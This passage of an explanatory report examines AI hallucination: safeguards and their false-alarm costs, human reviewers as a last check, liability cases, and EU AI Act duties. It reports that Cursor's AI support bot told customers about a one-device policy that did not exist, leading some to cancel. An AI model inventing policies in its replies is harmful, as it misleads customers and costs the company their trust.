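Limited permissions restrict the harm an invented item can cause, but they do not catch it. An agent that can draft an order for Clutterine but not send it cannot cause a delivery. For coding agents, the security company recommends in its article installing suggested packages in a disposable environment with restricted network access, where malware has little to steal, and having a person approve unfamiliar ones. These precautions are sensible, but the company did not test them in the article.

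The system can stop and ask for confirmation before steps that are hard to undo, such as paying money, deleting records or giving a patient a drug. The request should show what will happen in terms a person can check. "Refund £80 to Maria Lopez, order of 3 May" might prompt someone to notice the wrong customer, while "Proceed with refund?" would not. If the system asks about every small step, people will probably start approving without reading.

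### What false alarms cost

Any of these checks can block something valid. Suppose a hospital adds a check that catches 90% of invented items but wrongly blocks 1% of valid ones. The result depends heavily on how common inventions are:

| Invented items per 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Valid items blocked | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 95 | 83% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 99 | 48% |
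| 10 | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8% |

If half of the inventions in the middle row would have led to a wrong order, the check prevents 45 wrong orders and blocks 99 valid items. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to resolve each of the 189 alarms, preventing one wrong order takes 21 minutes of work, which seems well worth it. In the bottom row, it takes about two hours. That may still be worthwhile for a dangerous drug, but not for a spelling variant in a billing record.

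Besides taking time, a safeguard may block a medicine that a patient needs today. Sending a flagged item to a pharmacist therefore does less harm than deleting it.

The table also shows why a better model can make a check less useful. A better model invents fewer items, but the number of false alarms hardly changes, so a larger share of the alarms are false. If eleven out of twelve alarms are false, staff may begin to dismiss them all, including the correct one.

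### People as the last check

Many systems rely on a person to catch any remaining errors, but people often miss them in fluent text. Gurram's annotators accepted some answers from agents that had called no tool, and physicians in Barrit and colleagues' experiment often made harmful decisions when a model steered them that way. Neither experiment measured how often people miss an invented drug, but the second shows that expertise alone is weak protection.

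People have caught inventions when they had a reason to check and a source to check against. Opposing lawyers search for the cases cited against them because they want to win. The engineer at Softjourn checked the package because the company required it. Gurram's annotators, by contrast, had no record of what the agent had done. If each medicine in a summary appeared next to the sentence in the patient's file that supports it, a reviewer would see that Clutterine had no such sentence, without needing to know every drug by heart.

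User ratings of a safeguard don't show how well it catches invented items. Raj and Sahu had 24 computer science students rate a version of their detector, and the average was 4.4 out of 5. The students were classmates of one of the researchers, and the survey did not count how many invented packages the tool helped them catch.

A hospital could test its reviewers by slipping invented drugs into copies of old summaries and counting how many the reviewers find. If they caught 40 out of 50, their true detection rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%. The planted names should resemble those that models produce, since "entermolecule chemistry" would be too easy to spot. The fakes should also appear about as rarely as they do in real work, because reviewers read much more carefully when they expect one on every page than when they have not seen one for a month.

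## Who has to prevent these errors, and what do standards and law require?

The company that trains a model and the company that builds it into a product can each add safeguards that the other cannot. In the hospital example, the model's developer could have trained it to flag any drug it could not find in the patient's file, and the maker of the ordering program could have made the program stop at an unknown drug name. Either step might have kept the patient from getting the wrong tablets, but people disagree about which company should be required to act.

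### A faulty model or a faulty system?

On one view, hallucination is a defect in the model, so the developer should fix it. A hospital that buys access to a closed model cannot retrain it. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to pretraining and to tests that reward guessing, and developers control the pretraining and choose which tests to prioritize. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that when hundreds of applications depend on one model, a single fault can make them all fail together. It also seems wasteful for a thousand companies to each build a filter against an error that one developer could reduce in the model itself.

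On the other view, whoever builds a product with a language model has to plan for invented content, because everybody knows that these models make things up. The generative AI volume of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) calls such errors "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". The effect of an invented drug depends on the surrounding system, and the model's developer rarely knows whether an answer goes to a curious reader or to an ordering program. Gipiškis and colleagues observe in their catalogue that the companies deploying a system are sometimes better placed to test it, because they understand their own use and can more easily foresee how it might fail. The right amount of caution also depends on the use. A hospital may want a model that declines to answer whenever it is in doubt, but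 such a model would be useless to a novelist.

Few people hold either view without qualification. NIST groups these errors with "technical / model risks", but says the danger comes from users believing them and acting on them. Gipiškis and colleagues list correlated failures among systems that share a model, and also encourage deployers to report critical problems to the developer. Both sides can accept that developers should reduce and disclose errors and that builders should test their own products. It is harder to agree on who is responsible for the damage when developers and builders both do too little.

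How the work of preventing these errors is divided could reasonably depend on the kind of name. A builder can look up software packages in a registry, which is easier and more reliable than waiting for a better model. With diseases, more depends on whether the model can flag an unfamiliar name.

### Chatbots that invented company policies

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian small-claims tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt was booking flights in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website said customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

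Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it in February 2024. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

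The case is weaker evidence about hallucination than its fame suggests, because the chatbot's answer may have come from a badly written script. The conversation took place before ChatGPT came out, and Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked. Nobody sued the chatbot's supplier, so the case left open whether an airline could recover its losses from one. But the reasoning applies regardless of the technology, because a company is responsible for the information its website gives customers, much as a lawyer is responsible for the cases cited in a brief.

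Cursor, a coding tool, provides a clearer example of invention. In April 2025, some customers found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One wrote to customer support, and an AI support bot called "Sam" replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed. The exchange spread online, and people said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael Truell apologised, and the company refunded the customer and said it would label its AI replies.

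People decided to cancel because of a policy that never existed. The dispute did not go to court, and Cursor did not try to blame the developer of the underlying model. Cursor was also unusually well placed to prevent the error, because a company can list all its own policies. A program could have held back any reply that mentioned a policy not on the list.

Developers have also faced legal claims. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, citing the company's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and the fact that the journalist soon realized the accusation was false and never published it. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed on X that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers.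 The court treated the claim as xAI's own. The two courts applied different laws. In both cases the developer also ran the chatbot, so neither ruling settles who is liable when one company trains the model and another offers it to the public.

### What a list of risks can do

A tribunal assigns responsibility after the damage, while official frameworks and catalogues of risks are meant to help companies prevent it.

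NIST calls these errors "confabulation", a term that covers confidently stated false content, including output that contradicts the user's input or the model's own earlier statements. Some commenters had objected that "hallucination" attributes human qualities to a machine, though "confabulation" is also a term from psychiatry. In one of NIST's examples, which is close to the hospital case, a false summary of a patient's records could lead doctors to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. NIST advises particular attention where a model feeds into consequential decisions, and it suggests reviewing the sources and citations in a system's output, among other actions. Companies don't have to follow this advice, because the framework is voluntary. The generative AI volume was already non-binding when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

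*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's list of AI risks, which includes hallucination and links it to NIST's entry on confabulation. A company goes through the list and decides which risks apply to its product. It then plans a response to each, with software, human oversight or both, and can keep a record of the risks it ruled out. According to the hallucination entry, people may build false output into later work. But the entry defines hallucination as content that is inaccurate with respect to the model's training data or input. Read literally, this definition leaves out bixonimania, the hoax disease, because a model that had learned about it from the hoax papers would be repeating its training data correctly.

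The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues has no risk source called hallucination. It cites an article about Air Canada's chatbot under "deceptive behavior leading to unauthorized actions", where someone worried about invented refund rules might not look. Other entries cover parts of the problem, such as models whose stated confidence does not match their accuracy. Gipiškis and colleagues offer the catalogue as a checklist to make companies less likely to overlook a risk, but they warn that it is not exhaustive and deliberately leave out when to use each measure.

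A checklist entry makes somebody think about the risk before the product is on sale, and it gives a hospital and its supplier a common word for it. But the entry doesn't prevent errors by itself. The hospital could write "hallucination: a doctor reviews each summary" and still run an ordering program that picks the closest spelling. A more useful entry would name the kinds of things the model might invent, every program that receives them, the record to check them against, and the person who deals with a failed check.

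### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into law. It has one set of rules for AI systems in sensitive uses, which it calls high-risk, and another for general-purpose models.

Most of the duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, usually the company that builds it. Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. Hacker and colleagues conclude that this duty must cover hallucination. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. If the hospital's software counted as high-risk, its maker would have to consider both the invented drug and the closest-spelling rule.

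The Act sets no maximum hallucination rate. A supplier could truthfully state that a summariser is 99% accurate per word even if 3% of its summaries contain an invented item. Technical standards could specify the unit for measuring accuracy, but they are not finished.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that they were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, credit assessment or law enforcement. The duties start on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies the standards before the duties apply.

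Even then, the rules will not cover many of the settings where people encounter hallucinated concepts. Hacker and colleagues point out that many typical uses of chatbots are not on the Act's high-risk list. An airline's refund bot or a coding assistant would normally fall outside it. A tool that helps judges research the law would be high-risk, but the same tool in a lawyer's office probably would not be.

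A separate law, the EU's Digital Services Act, gives online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users extra duties to assess and reduce risks to society. Hacker and colleagues argue that these duties cover invented claims about elections or individuals when a platform has built a model into its service. This could matter for the AI summaries above search results, which many people read without choosing to use a chatbot.

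### Do falling error rates put hallucination outside the rules for advanced models?

The Act's strictest duties for developers cover only general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models have applied to new releases since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission enforces them starting a year later. Developers can follow the EU's code of practice or demonstrate compliance another way.

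The code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists a tendency to "hallucinate" in Appendix 1.3 as a potential source of systemic risk. The four risks that the code specifies are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so hallucination is not one of them. Hacker and colleagues describe it more broadly than the code does, as a potential systemic risk in itself. A company that signs the code has to consider whether the tendency could contribute to a larger harm, such as a major accident, but the code does not limit how often a model may invent things.

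The Act defines systemic risk as "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Hacker and colleagues explain why hallucination fits this definition badly. If newer models hallucinate less, the risk is greater in older models and so is hardly specific to the newest. They cite a 2024 study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. But they also suggest that an advanced model may present its inventions more convincingly, making people more likely to act on them. They see at best a "narrow road" to including hallucination, and would rather stop tying systemic risk to the most advanced models.

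Error rates have fallen for some kinds of hallucination but not others. Leading models now get far fewer hard factual questions wrong than in 2025. But Gemini 3.6 Flash described invented terms slightly more often than its predecessor did, and the five newer models in Churilov's study invented software packages about as often as the commercial models of 2024 did.

A lower rate also does not guarantee a lower risk, because people give better models longer tasks with less supervision. If errors are independent, a model that invents something in 0.1% of its steps has about a 39% chance of doing so at least once in a 500-step task, about the same as a model with a 1% rate in a 50-step task. An agent that can place orders can also do more damage with an invented drug than a chatbot can. The code lists long-horizon planning and tool use among the capabilities that can create systemic risk, so the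 danger of errors in long tasks and tool use seems a better reason to include hallucination than persuasive prose is. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) notes that Recital 110, part of the Act's introduction, names model reliability as a source of systemic risk, which also supports including hallucination.

Falling rates therefore count against calling hallucination a systemic risk in itself, but not against listing it as a possible contributor to one.

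Rules for the most advanced models still miss the models that make up the most. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that made up 48% of its package names is far below the training threshold. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to tell the companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do, which would help a builder decide what to check. But the Act exempts free and open-source models from that duty unless they pose systemic risk. A hospital that runs a small open model on its own computers to protect patients' privacy may therefore have a model that often makes things up and no legal right to be told about it.
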